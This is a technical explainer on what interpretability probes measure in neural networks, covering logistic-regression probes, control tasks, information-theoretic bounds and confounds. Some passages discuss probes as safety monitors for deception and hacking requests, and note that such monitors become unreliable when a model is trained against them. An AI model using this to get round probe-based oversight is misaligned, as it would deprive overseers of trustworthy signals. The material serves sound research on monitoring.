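# What interpretability probes measure inside neural networks, and what they do not show about behaviour

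## How a probe reads a neural network

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property of a text or an image from the numbers a neural network computes while processing it. The property might be a word's part of speech, or something that matters for safety, such as whether a user wants help with a cyberattack or whether a statement is false. Probes take little extra computation, since the network has to compute those numbers anyway. Google DeepMind runs probes on public versions of its Gemini model to catch requests for help with hacking, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind them.

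Much of the disagreement about probes comes from people inferring more from a good score than the procedure supports. This section therefore describes the procedure in detail and treats what a good score proves as a separate question.

### From text to activations

A language model takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. It first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and looks up a starting list of numbers for each token. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has two working parts: an attention step, which moves information between positions in the text, and a small network called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the list at each position separately. Neither part overwrites the list. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write it, leaving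 out some rescaling, each part adds its output to what is already there:

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the running total after layer $\ell$. The model computes its next-token probabilities from the total after the last layer.

An activation is the list of numbers at one layer for one position in the text. Because the list has a fixed length, it is also a vector, a point in a space with one dimension per number. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) concentrates on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation. In this model, an eight-token sentence produces 256 activations, or about a million numbers. Inspecting them one at a time rarely helps, because a single number often rises for several unrelated concepts.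 A probe instead uses a weighted combination of them.

### Building a probe for false statements

Probing starts with labelled examples. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) generated theirs from templates such as "The city of X is in Y", with similar sets for Spanish vocabulary and for which of two numbers is larger. They used simple, uncontroversial statements about facts the models had very likely learned. The labels come from an atlas or a dictionary, not from the model's own answers.

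Then the researcher has to choose which token and layer to read. Attention in these models runs only backwards, so the activation at the last token can draw on the whole sentence, while the activation at the first token cannot. Marks and Tegmark read the full stop at the end, at layer 15 in LLaMA-2-13B. They found this position by activation patching, which means replacing activations in one run with those from another and checking whether the output changes accordingly. The choice mattered because when they read the last word instead of the full stop, the activations sometimes clustered by the word itself, with all the statements ending in "China" grouped together.

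Other groups choose layers and tokens differently. Poulis and colleagues also read the final token, but they fit a separate probe at every layer. Simple facts about cities became almost perfectly separable by layer 4, while sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" became separable much later. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) describes picking the five best layers for one kind of probe, then comparing several kinds of probe and ways of selecting tokens at those layers. Averaging over all the tokens worked best. The probes in *Telling FIBS* (2026) cover six layers, from 30 to 90 per cent of the way through the model. There is no agreed rule, and a researcher who tries many layers and reports the best one will report an inflated score unless the final test uses data not used in the search.

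The researcher then runs every statement through the model and stores the activation. The model stays frozen, meaning that its weights (the numbers it learned in training) do not change. The result is a table with one row per statement, 4,096 columns of activation values and a column of labels. The remaining steps use this table and do not require the language model.

Fitting a linear probe means finding one weight for each column, and the usual method is logistic regression. Poulis and colleagues subtract the average training activation $\mu$ from each activation $h$, take the weighted sum, and squash it to a value between 0 and 1. For a probe that gives high scores to false statements, this is

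$$p(\text{false} \mid h) = \sigma\big(w \cdot (h - \mu)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The score is the weighted sum $s = w \cdot (h - \mu)$. Training adjusts $w$ to reduce the loss, which is the average of $\log(1 + e^{-ys})$ over the examples, where $y$ is $+1$ for a false statement and $-1$ for a true one. The loss is small when false statements have large positive scores and true ones have large negative scores.

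### A worked example with two numbers

Suppose each of a model's activations had two numbers instead of 4,096. The values below are invented. The first four statements are for training the probe, and the last four are for testing it.

| Statement | Label | Activation | Score | Probability of "false" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in Japan | false | (4, 2) | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| Lima is in Norway | false | (2, 0) | 1.5 | 0.82 |
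| Paris is in France | true | (2, 3) | −1.5 | 0.18 |
| Lima is in Peru | true | (0, 1) | −1.5 | 0.18 |
| Oslo is in Egypt | false | (5, 3) | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| Cairo is in Canada | false | (1, 1) | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| Oslo is in Norway | true | (1, 2) | −1.5 | 0.18 |
| Cairo is in Egypt | true | (3, 2) | 0.5 | 0.62 |

Neither number is enough by itself to tell true statements from false ones. The first is 2 for both a false statement about Lima and a true one about Paris. The second is 0 or 2 for the false training statements and 1 or 3 for the true ones, so no cut-off separates them.

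The average training activation is (2, 1.5). With both weights at zero, every score is 0 and the loss is 0.69. With weights (1, −1), which subtract the second number from the first, both false training statements score 1.5, both true ones score −1.5, and the loss falls to 0.20. Doubling the weights would reduce the loss to 0.05 without changing how any statement is classified, so practitioners usually add a penalty on large weights.

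A cruder method, the mean difference, needs no fitting. It is the difference between the average activations of the false and true statements: (3, 1) − (1, 2) = (2, −1). This direction also separates the four training statements, but it differs from (1, −1). Marks and Tegmark explain why the two methods can give different directions. When the data separate cleanly, logistic regression looks for the widest gap between the two groups, and another feature that overlaps with truth can tilt the result. They found the mean difference about as accurate as logistic regression for classifying statements. The choice of direction matters more when researchers want to shift the model's activations along it.

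A probe's success on its training statements proves very little, because a linear probe with 4,096 weights can usually fit any labels on a few hundred statements, including random ones. Researchers therefore hold back part of the data for testing. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) uses 80 per cent of its data for training and 20 per cent for testing. A property counts as decodable when a stated kind of probe predicts it on examples that were not used to train the probe.

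A cut-off at zero classifies two of the four test statements in the table correctly, which is no better than guessing. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) instead measures how well the scores rank the statements. It is the chance that a random positive example, here a false statement, scores higher than a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The false statement scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of a false and a true test statement, so the AUROC is 0.75. Lowering the cut-off to −1 would flag both false statements but also one true one. AUROC does not depend on the cut-off, which makes it useful for comparing probes, but someone has to choose a cut-off before a probe can trigger anything.

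AUROC can also fall below 0.5. Poulis and colleagues took probes from layers 4 to 10 that were nearly perfect on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" and applied them to statements containing "not". The AUROC was close to 0, meaning the probes ranked almost every true statement below the false ones.

Plain accuracy, the share of examples on the right side of a cut-off, is also a common measure. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes work by Bürger and colleagues in which a classifier on layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, after some preprocessing, sorted unambiguous truths and falsehoods with 94 per cent accuracy. It also compares probing to decoding brain scans, except that researchers have perfect access to every artificial neuron.

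### Thermometers in an image classifier

The name "probe" comes from Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) traces the idea to studies from 2015 that predicted grammatical and other properties from word vectors. Alain and Bengio worked on networks that classify images, and tested how well a linear classifier could predict an image's category from each layer's output. They compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network, and required that taking the temperature never influence the model.

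In ResNet-50, an image network, the probes' error rate fell almost continuously, from 99 per cent on the raw input to 31 per cent at the last block of layers. Later layers cannot hold more information about the picture than earlier ones, because each layer computes only from what came before, but they arrange the information in a more usable form. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a lion stored as a page of computer code and the same lion as a photograph. The code holds more information, but only the photograph would help a person recognise the danger in time to run. A linear probe measures how conveniently a network has arranged information, so a low score does not mean that the information is missing.

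A probe can do well on a network that has learned nothing. In one reported experiment on handwritten digits, the layers of an untrained network with random weights were enough to cut the probes' error from 8 per cent to 2 per cent.

### Other readers

A non-linear probe replaces the weighted sum with a small neural network. *Telling FIBS* uses one with 256 hidden units. Non-linear probes do not always score higher, and in *How Context Shapes Truth* they did worse than logistic regression. An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token position, whereas a simpler probe uses the last token or a plain average. The research group EleutherAI found that attention probes mostly performed about as well as whichever of those two simpler methods suited the dataset.

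A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained without labels to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned list. Researchers then have to work out what each feature stands for.

Some tools describe activations in words. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer questions about another model's activations. One of the trained models named a secret word that the other model had learned to hint at without ever writing. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), one copy of a model describes an activation in text, and a second copy rebuilds the activation from the description. Anthropic warns that the descriptions sometimes contain invented details, and that the method takes too much computation to run on every token of a long transcript.

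### Reading a model and changing it

All of these methods can leave the model unchanged. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) divides its field into reading representations and controlling them. Controlling representations is only one of four ways to change what a model does, for example, to stop a chatbot from repeatedly telling its users false things.

A developer can change a model's activations while it runs. Steering adds a vector to the activations, such as one that points away from the activations of false statements. Ablation removes a component of the model or a direction from its activations. Neither method changes the weights, so the model returns to its original behaviour when the intervention stops.

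Changing how a model is trained changes its weights. For example, the developer might filter the training data or reward answers that human raters judge to be true. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes such safeguards as "baked into the model parameters".

Changing a network's architecture changes the kind of computation it performs. Barez and colleagues survey several designs meant to make networks easier to interpret from the start. One is the Kolmogorov–Arnold network, which learns the curves that are fixed in advance in an ordinary network.

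The developer could also change the model's prompts, the filters on its input and output, or its permissions, without changing the model itself. A sandbox, for example, limits a model's permissions so that it can't post to the internet or edit files.

A probe produces a number, and any effect on the chatbot's behaviour comes from what people or other software do with that number. In the set-up that Kramár and colleagues describe, a score above a threshold can trigger a protective measure in place of the normal reply, without changing the model's weights. If a developer trains the model to get low probe scores, however, those scores help determine the weights, and the *International AI Safety Report* notes that monitors can become unreliable under that kind of optimisation.

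### What people conclude from a good score

Suppose a probe for false statements reaches an AUROC of 0.99 on held-out sentences about cities. Someone could use this result to support at least seven claims.

1. The information is decodable. Some weighted sum of the activations separates false city statements from true ones. The test bears on this directly, though a careful researcher also measures selectivity, the margin over a matched task with arbitrary labels.
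2. The property is falsehood. If some other feature goes along with the labels, such as how unusual a sentence is, the probe may have picked up that confound.
3. The model uses the information. Belinkov counts this gap among the main limitations of the method: researchers fit the probe separately from the model, so what it finds may play no part in the model's answers.
4. The model believes that the statement is false, or intends to deceive when it produces one. For this, a pattern at a full stop would have to amount to a mental state, or to something that does the same work.
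5. The score foretells conduct. A high reading would have to go with lying or cheating in situations that look nothing like sentences about cities.
6. The direction gives control, so that pushing the activations the other way makes the model more truthful.
7. An outside overseer can rely on the probe. A regulator who sees low scores could then conclude that the model is not deceiving anyone.

The list runs roughly from modest to ambitious claims, but each claim does not always depend on the one before it. A probe could work as an alarm even if the model never used the information the probe reads, just as a barometer can help predict a storm without causing it. Each claim therefore needs its own evidence. Barez and colleagues approve of using probes to establish that information is present and for early detection, but they list judging a model's alignment or safety from probe results as an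 inappropriate use.

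## What a probe's accuracy says about decodable information

The weakest of the seven claims is that some probe can decode a property from the activations. This is often shortened to "the information is there", which is nearly uninformative. A network computes its activations from the text, so they cannot contain any information about a label that the text does not. For example, the words "Paris is in Japan" already determine that the sentence is false, since the location of Paris is fixed.

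Information theory states this exactly. The entropy $H(T)$ of a label $T$ is the uncertainty about it, measured in bits. A label that is "false" half the time has an entropy of 1 bit. The mutual information between the label and an activation $R$ is the part of that uncertainty that disappears once someone sees the activation:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

By the data processing inequality, no computation on a sentence $S$ can increase its mutual information with $T$. For any function $f$ of the sentence, including a whole neural network, $I(T; f(S)) \le I(T; S)$.

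Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that the activations of BERT, a Google language model from 2018, hold exactly as much information about grammar as the input sentence does. They assume that no two sentences produce identical activations, which is almost certain if one ignores rounding. Someone could then, in principle, recover the sentence from its activations. The argument doesn't depend on training, so it applies equally to a network with random weights. Showing that grammatical information is present therefore doesn't distinguish a trained model from an untrained one or from the sentence itself.

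### The case for the strongest probe

Someone might still want to measure mutual information, and Pimentel and colleagues worked out how a probe should do it. Nobody can compute $H(T \mid R)$ directly, since it depends on the true probabilities of the labels. A probe supplies estimated probabilities $q$. Its expected loss on new data, the cross-entropy $H_q(T \mid R)$, is never smaller than $H(T \mid R)$, and the excess is the probe's own error. This gives a lower bound:

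$$I(T;R) \ge H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

A better probe raises the bound towards the true value. On this account, researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex, which contradicts the usual advice to keep probes simple.

Experiments by Pimentel and colleagues show how little such a measurement can reveal about a model. The task was to predict parts of speech, such as noun or verb. In English, the labels had an entropy of 3.61 bits, and a deep probe on BERT's activations left 0.23 bits of uncertainty. A probe on fastText vectors, which are the same for a word in every sentence, left 0.39 bits, so BERT's processing of context added an estimated 0.16 bits of information. In Basque, the BERT probe did worse than the fastText probe, leaving 0.36 bits against 0.29. But BERT's activations cannot contain less information about the labels than the fastText vectors do, because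 the activations determine the word and therefore its fastText vector. The BERT probe had missed some of the information, even though the researchers trained 50 probes for each estimate and kept the best.

The bound can also be very loose. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) describes linear probes on five variants of a model that handles images and text, using questions with four possible answers. The answer to such a question carries at most 1.39 nats of information (a nat is 1.44 bits), and the lower bounds ranged from 0 to 0.15 nats. For three variants, the probe's loss was higher than the entropy of the labels. This makes the bound negative, so the paper sets it to zero, which is compatible with any amount of information.

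### Information for a limited reader

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from an army that intercepts encrypted messages. By Shannon's definition the messages hold plenty of information about the enemy's plans, since unlimited computation would decrypt them. An army without the key learns almost nothing. They therefore define information relative to a family $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors that the reader is allowed to use. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average loss that any member of the family can reach:

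$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[x](y)\big]$$

Usable information is the amount by which seeing $X$ lowers that loss, compared with predicting from nothing ($\varnothing$):

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

This quantity is ordinary mutual information if $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains only linear probes, it measures how much information a linear probe can extract.

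An example shows the difference between mutual information and linearly usable information. Suppose an activation has two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each independently 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the label is "yes" when exactly one of them is 1. The activation determines the label, so the mutual information is the full 1 bit. But no weighted sum of the two numbers helps predict the label, because raising the weight on $x_1$ improves the prediction when $x_2$ is 0 and worsens it equally when $x_2$ is 1. The best linear probe therefore gives "yes" a probability of 50 per cent every time, and the linearly usable information is 0 bits. If the next layer adds the product $x_1x_2$ as a third number, a linear probe can recover the whole bit, because $x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2$ equals 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no".

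Computation can create usable information, even though it cannot create mutual information. Xu and colleagues think this is why learning features is worthwhile, and it explains the falling error of Alain and Bengio's probes. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) states that a network encoding a label in a highly non-linear form can have high total information about the label but low usable information.

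Pimentel and colleagues accept that BERT may make grammar easier to extract. They say that "ease of extraction" still lacks a rigorous definition, except possibly in the work of Xu and colleagues, and they call for one. Their argument for using the strongest probe applies to measuring total information. A researcher who wants to know what form the information takes in the network has to fix the family of probes first and report it with the score.

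### Why training accuracy shows nothing

Suppose a researcher has 500 labelled statements and a linear probe that reads activations of 4,096 numbers. Stack the activations into a table $X$ with 500 rows. Assume they are in general position, which here means that no row is a weighted sum of the others. Activations of distinct sentences usually meet this condition. Then the equation $Xw = y$ has a solution for every possible list $y$ of 500 labels, each $+1$ or $-1$. One solution is

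$$w = X^\top (XX^\top)^{-1} y$$

With these weights, every statement scores exactly $+1$ or $-1$, as its label requires. This holds whether the labels come from an atlas or from 500 coin tosses. There are $2^{500}$ ways to label the statements, about $3 \times 10^{150}$, and a linear probe can fit every one perfectly. It can still separate the statements after the average activation is subtracted, as long as both labels occur. The guarantee holds for up to 4,096 examples, and even with 8,192 examples a linear probe without a constant term can fit half of all possible labellings.

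Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) found in *On the data requirements of probing* that common probing datasets range from hundreds of examples to more than 100,000.

A linear probe trained on random labels can only guess at held-out labels, because the coin tosses for the training statements give no information about the coin tosses for the others. Its accuracy on a small test set can still differ from 50 per cent by chance. On 100 balanced statements, guessing gives an accuracy between 40 and 60 per cent about 19 times in 20. Zhu and colleagues also warn that a difference of only about half a percentage point between two probes in a pilot study may not be real.

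Xu and colleagues prove a more general version. With probability at least $1 - 2\delta$, the usable information estimated from $N$ examples differs from the true value by at most

$$4\,\mathfrak{R}_N + 2B\sqrt{\frac{2\log(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

Here $B$ limits how extreme the log-probabilities can be, and $\mathfrak{R}_N$ measures how well the family of probes can fit random noise on $N$ examples. A family that can fit anything has a large $\mathfrak{R}_N$, so the bound guarantees very little. For linear regression with a cap on the size of the weights, the bound shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$ and has no separate term for the number of dimensions, which is a good reason to penalise large weights.

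### Control tasks

A probe can score well on held-out sentences by memorising the labels of words that also appear in the training data. If it has memorised that "table" is a noun, it will label "table" correctly in most new sentences, whether or not the network encodes anything about nouns. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a way to measure how much a probe can do by memorising.

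Their real task was to assign one of 45 parts of speech to each word in a standard collection of English text. For the control task, they drew a random tag for each distinct word, with common tags drawn more often, and used it every time the word occurred, so "dog" might be an adverb in every sentence. They trained the same kind of probe on the same activations with these arbitrary tags and tested it on held-out sentences. A probe can do well on the control task only by recognising each word and remembering its tag, so it can only guess for words that never occurred in training. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the arbitrary ones.

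The activations came from ELMo, a 2018 language model, and from a version of it whose context-processing layers had random weights. The table's accuracies on arbitrary tags for the second layer and the untrained network were calculated from the reported accuracy and selectivity.

| Activations | Probe | Real tags (%) | Arbitrary tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, first layer | linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
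| ELMo, first layer | 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, first layer | 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| ELMo, second layer | linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Untrained layers | linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| Untrained layers | 1,000 hidden units | 97.1 | 95.5 | 1.6 |

On the first layer, the accuracies of the linear and non-linear probes on the real tags differ by a tenth of a percentage point, but the non-linear probe also learned 92.8 per cent of a meaningless tagging, and the linear probe memorised a good deal of it too. Cutting the non-linear probe's hidden units from 1,000 to 10 barely reduced its accuracy and made it far more selective. Dropout, the usual method of restraining such probes by randomly switching off inputs during training, did not reliably help. Probes were more accurate on the first layer but more selective on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest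 that probes on the first layer rely more on the identity of the word.

Selectivity also helps identify accuracy scores inflated by imbalanced data. *ChronoLens* (2026) reports accuracies of 0.95 to 0.97 for probes that classify speech acts. But the most common class made up 84% to 96% of the test examples, and selectivity was only 0.05 to 0.21.

Belinkov points out that the method does not transfer easily to whole sentences. Words recur, so a probe can carry an arbitrary tag from training to test, but a statement about a city usually occurs only once. If each statement gets its own random label, no probe of any capacity can predict the held-out labels, and selectivity reduces to the margin over guessing. The control in *Cosine Misleads* has this weakness because it gives each question a random answer letter. The selectivity of more than 25 points for one set of probes is therefore weak evidence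 of how much those probes could memorise.

A control works better when it preserves a shortcut that the probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with earlier activations than with later ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. The real probes beat this control by an average AUROC margin of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. All 50 probes had a positive margin, so position alone cannot explain their scores.

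A probe that detects only a confound can still be highly selective, because randomising the labels breaks their link with the confound as well as with the target property. Barez and colleagues therefore go too far in taking high selectivity to indicate that the representation genuinely encodes the property.

### What survives the objection to control tasks

Pimentel and colleagues object that such a control task barely resembles language. The ideal solution is a look-up table, which requires no learning. It returns the tag a word had in training, or the most common tag if the word is new. Choosing probes for selectivity therefore means choosing probes that are bad at memorising. They see no reason to penalise memorising, since learning the words of a language is largely memorisation.

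The two groups also interpret the same errors differently. In names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", the non-linear probe often labelled "Systems" as a plural proper noun, while the linear probe more often gave the correct singular tag. Hewitt and Liang suspected that the larger probe was combining separate cues for plurals and names into a distinction that ELMo had not made. Pimentel and colleagues reply that more accurate probes make fewer mistakes overall, so the solution is an even better probe. That reply works for estimating total information, but it does not help someone who wants to know which combinations the network had already formed and which the probe added.

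*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that a random control task has nothing to do with the representation. Its method, which uses prompts to draw labels out of the language model, reached 74.48 per cent accuracy on arbitrary part-of-speech tags. By the logic of control tasks, that made it the least selective method tested, although other experiments in the same paper suggested the opposite. But activations encode which word the model is processing, and the arbitrary tag depends only on the word, so a probe's success on the control partly reflects how easily it can recover the word from the activation.

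The comparison is sounder than this interpretation of it. Pimentel's group proposed degrading the representation instead of the labels, for example by replacing each activation with a fixed vector for its word. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) shows, in theory and in experiments, that the two kinds of control are equivalent as long as the control is randomised. Selectivity measures how much better a specified kind of probe does on real labels than on arbitrary ones, for a given set of activations and data. This is one rough measure of how easily the probe can decode the information, but it cannot show how much of the result is due to the network and how much to the probe.

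### Charging for the probe

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures in bits how easily labels can be extracted from activations. In its setup, Alice has the activations and their labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as short a message as possible. If both have a probe that gives probability $p$ to the correct label, sending that label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. But Bob does not start with the probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to convey it.

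Sending the true-or-false labels for 1,000 statements, half of them false, takes 1,000 bits. A probe that always gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 reduces this to 152 bits. But if describing the probe's weights takes another 900 bits, the total is 1,052, which is more than sending the labels without the probe. A probe that has merely memorised the labels needs a long description, which cancels the apparent reduction.

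Voita and Titov calculate the total in two ways. The variational code charges for the weights directly. Alice and Bob agree in advance on a distribution $\alpha$ over possible weights, and training produces a second distribution $\beta$:

$$L^{\text{var}} = \mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) + \mathbb{E}_{w \sim \beta}\Big[\sum_{i} \log_2 \frac{1}{p_w(y_i \mid x_i)}\Big]$$

The first term measures how far $\beta$ has moved from $\alpha$, and the second is the average code length of the labels when the weights $w$ are drawn from $\beta$. Weights that need little precision add little to the total code length.

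The online code never sends the weights. Alice sends a first small block of $t_1$ labels at full price, which is $\log_2 K$ bits each for $K$ classes. Both sides train the same probe on that block, use it to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue to the end:

$$L^{\text{online}} = t_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{j=2}^{S}\ \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{block } j} \log_2 \frac{1}{p_{j-1}(y_i \mid x_i)}$$

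Here $p_{j-1}$ is the probe trained on the first $j-1$ of the $S$ blocks. If a probe can learn the pattern from a few examples, the later blocks take few bits to encode.

They tested both codes on the real and arbitrary part-of-speech tags. On ELMo's lowest layer, which represents each word without its context, a non-linear probe was 96.3 per cent accurate on the arbitrary tags and 93.7 per cent on the real ones, so selectivity was negative. The variational code was still longer for the arbitrary tags, at 267 kilobits against 163 for the real ones, and the online code lengths were 302 and 173. On the next layer up, the variational code took 470 kilobits for the arbitrary tags and 85 for the real ones. Across ten probe designs on the lowest layer, accuracy was higher on the arbitrary tags in eight, but the code length was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

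Description length still depends on the type of probe and the agreed starting distribution, so it does not measure what a network contains independently of the probe. But it counts the probe's complexity explicitly instead of relying on a hand-picked limit on the probe's size. There is also some evidence that it relates to how models behave. Belinkov cites work by Lovering and colleagues in which models' predictions tended to agree with a property when it was easy to extract by this measure.

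### Untrained networks and plain text

A probe's accuracy, such as the 87.8 per cent Belinkov uses as an example, can't be called high or low without a baseline. One useful baseline is a network with random weights. In the ELMo experiments, a linear probe on untrained layers scored 96.3 per cent, within a point of the score on trained layers. Random layers still mix information from neighbouring words into each activation, and the probe learns to use it.

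Voita and Titov repeated the comparison on seven language tasks. For parts of speech, accuracy was 97.8 per cent on the first trained layer and 95.7 per cent on its untrained counterpart, with variational codes of 209 and 273 kilobits respectively. For grammatical phrases, the gap in accuracy was wider, at 86.4 against 77.6 per cent. For coreference, which asks whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the variational code was slightly longer for the second trained layer than for the untrained one, at 56.8 against 54.3 kilobits, but the online code was shorter for the trained layer.

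Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compares probes with the text itself. The floor is the score that a chosen set of simple inputs can achieve, such as counts of short strings of letters or words. The ceiling is the best score that the full input allows, and the headroom is the distance between them. The share of the headroom that a probe recovers is

$$\frac{\text{probe score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

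For numerical quantities the score is $R^2$, the share of the variation that the predictions account for. For labels, Garg uses accuracy instead.

This changes the interpretation of some well-known results. Predicting the locations of places in New York City from only the letters in their names gave an $R^2$ of 0.33, while published probes on two Llama-2 models scored 0.22 and 0.36. Word counts alone were 97 to 99 per cent accurate on Marks and Tegmark's statements about which of two numbers is larger or smaller, so a probe trained and tested on those statements could show little. But when Garg trained on the number statements and tested on Spanish translations, the accuracy of word counts fell to 49 per cent while the published probes reached 97 per cent, so the wording does not explain the probes' transfer.

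### Why a failed probe does not show absence

A probe can score poorly on a property that the network encodes. Researchers have often read a poor score as evidence that the property is missing, and Belinkov quotes several who did. The best-known counterexample comes from Othello-GPT, a small language model.

Othello is a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained Othello-GPT to predict legal next moves from lists of moves, without showing it the board or the rules. After training on 20 million synthetic games, the model made an illegal top prediction only 0.01 per cent of the time. They then trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty.

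Linear probes' error never fell below 20 per cent, compared with about 27 to 29 per cent on an untrained network. Non-linear probes reached an error of 1.7 per cent, compared with roughly 26 per cent on the untrained network. The moves completely determine the board, so the information was always present, but the high error on the untrained network shows that the non-linear probes were not simply computing the board from the moves. Li and colleagues concluded that any internal representation of the board did not have a simple linear form.

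Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, kept the probe linear but labelled each disc "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, instead of black or white. In their tests with the black and white labels, a linear probe reached only 75 per cent accuracy and a non-linear one reached 98.7. With the new labels, the linear probe's accuracy rose to as much as 99.6 per cent.

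Let $m$ be $+1$ for a disc that belongs to the player to move and $-1$ for one that belongs to the opponent, and let $t$ be $+1$ when black is to move and $-1$ when white is. The disc's colour, $+1$ for black and $-1$ for white, is the product $m \times t$. If the network stores $m$ and $t$ separately, a weight on $m$ gives the right colour on black's turns and the wrong one on white's, and, as in the two-number example, no weighted sum of the two recovers the product. A non-linear probe can compute the product. A linear probe could still tell empty squares from full ones. About 53 per cent of squares were empty in the data that Li and colleagues used, so a probe that did only this and guessed the colours would be about 76 per cent accurate, close to what the linear probes achieved.

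Garg's floor, a predictor that uses only who placed each disc and ignores every flip, gets 80 per cent of squares right, more than the earlier linear probe for black and white. For the "mine" and "yours" labels, a predictor of this kind reaches 81 per cent and the linear probe 99, so the probe must be picking up the effects of the flips. The linear form does not depend on the model's size either. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that first-layer probes reached similar accuracy on Othello models with one, four and eight layers. Nanda and colleagues also showed that changing the activations along the probe's directions changes the predicted moves, which is evidence that the model uses this information, not only that it can be decoded.

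Researchers first chose the wrong way to label discs in Othello, even though there were only a few natural options. A failed linear probe for a concept as loosely defined as deception leaves many more possible labels untested.

A fall in a probe's score can likewise be mistaken for a breakdown in the model's representation when the data have become less informative. Garg trained small models to combine the results of several studies of one effect, which requires them to infer how much the studies really differ. When the data changed so that chance errors within each study dominated, the probe's $R^2$ for a key intermediate quantity dropped from 0.64 to 0.40. The new data also contained less information about that quantity, which lowered the ceiling from 0.82 to 0.47. The probe recovered 78 per cent of the headroom before the change and 82 per cent after it.

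## Which property the probe has picked up

Selectivity and description length measure how easily a probe can decode a set of labels, but they can't establish what the labels stand for inside the network. Psychologists say that a test has construct validity if it measures the property in its name. A probe for falsehood may mostly measure how unusual a sentence is, just as a vocabulary quiz used as an intelligence test may mostly measure schooling.

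Held-out examples do not solve this problem if they come from the same collection as the training examples. Suppose another feature agrees with the label on 95 per cent of the test examples. A probe that reads only that feature will be 95 per cent accurate, and only the other 5 per cent of examples can reveal that it is reading the wrong one. If the feature and the label always agree, no test on that dataset can distinguish them, however large the dataset is.

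The usual alternative explanations for a probe's accuracy are format, topic, source and wording. Format covers layout, length and the number of answer options. Topic is a possible explanation when, for example, all the harmful requests in a dataset concern chemistry. Source is possible when each label comes from a different dataset, because the datasets may differ in many small ways in style and content. Wording is possible when the text reveals the property, as an instruction to lie does. A probe that detects such an instruction may be right about the property, but anyone could have learned the same thing by reading the text.

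### Reasoning types and dataset names

In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) examined whether a model represents deduction, induction and abduction (inference to the best explanation) differently. They gave Qwen3-14B, an open model with 40 layers, 250 questions from each of three benchmarks: LogiQA 2.0 for deduction, the science questions of ARC-Challenge for induction, and αNLI (which asks for the more likely explanation of two observations) for abduction. At layer 32, a linear probe on the last token of the question identified the type of reasoning with 100 per cent accuracy on held-out questions.

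The label for each question was just the benchmark it came from, so a probe for the name of the benchmark had the same task, and it also scored 100 per cent. One obvious difference between the benchmarks is that αNLI questions have two answer options and the others have four. But when the researchers dropped αNLI, the probe still separated the other two benchmarks almost perfectly, so vocabulary and subject matter must also have been enough. The paper reports 33.3 per cent accuracy for a predictor that uses only the number of options. This looks like a failed fit, because a rule that answers "abduction" for two options and "deduction" for four gets two thirds of the questions right.

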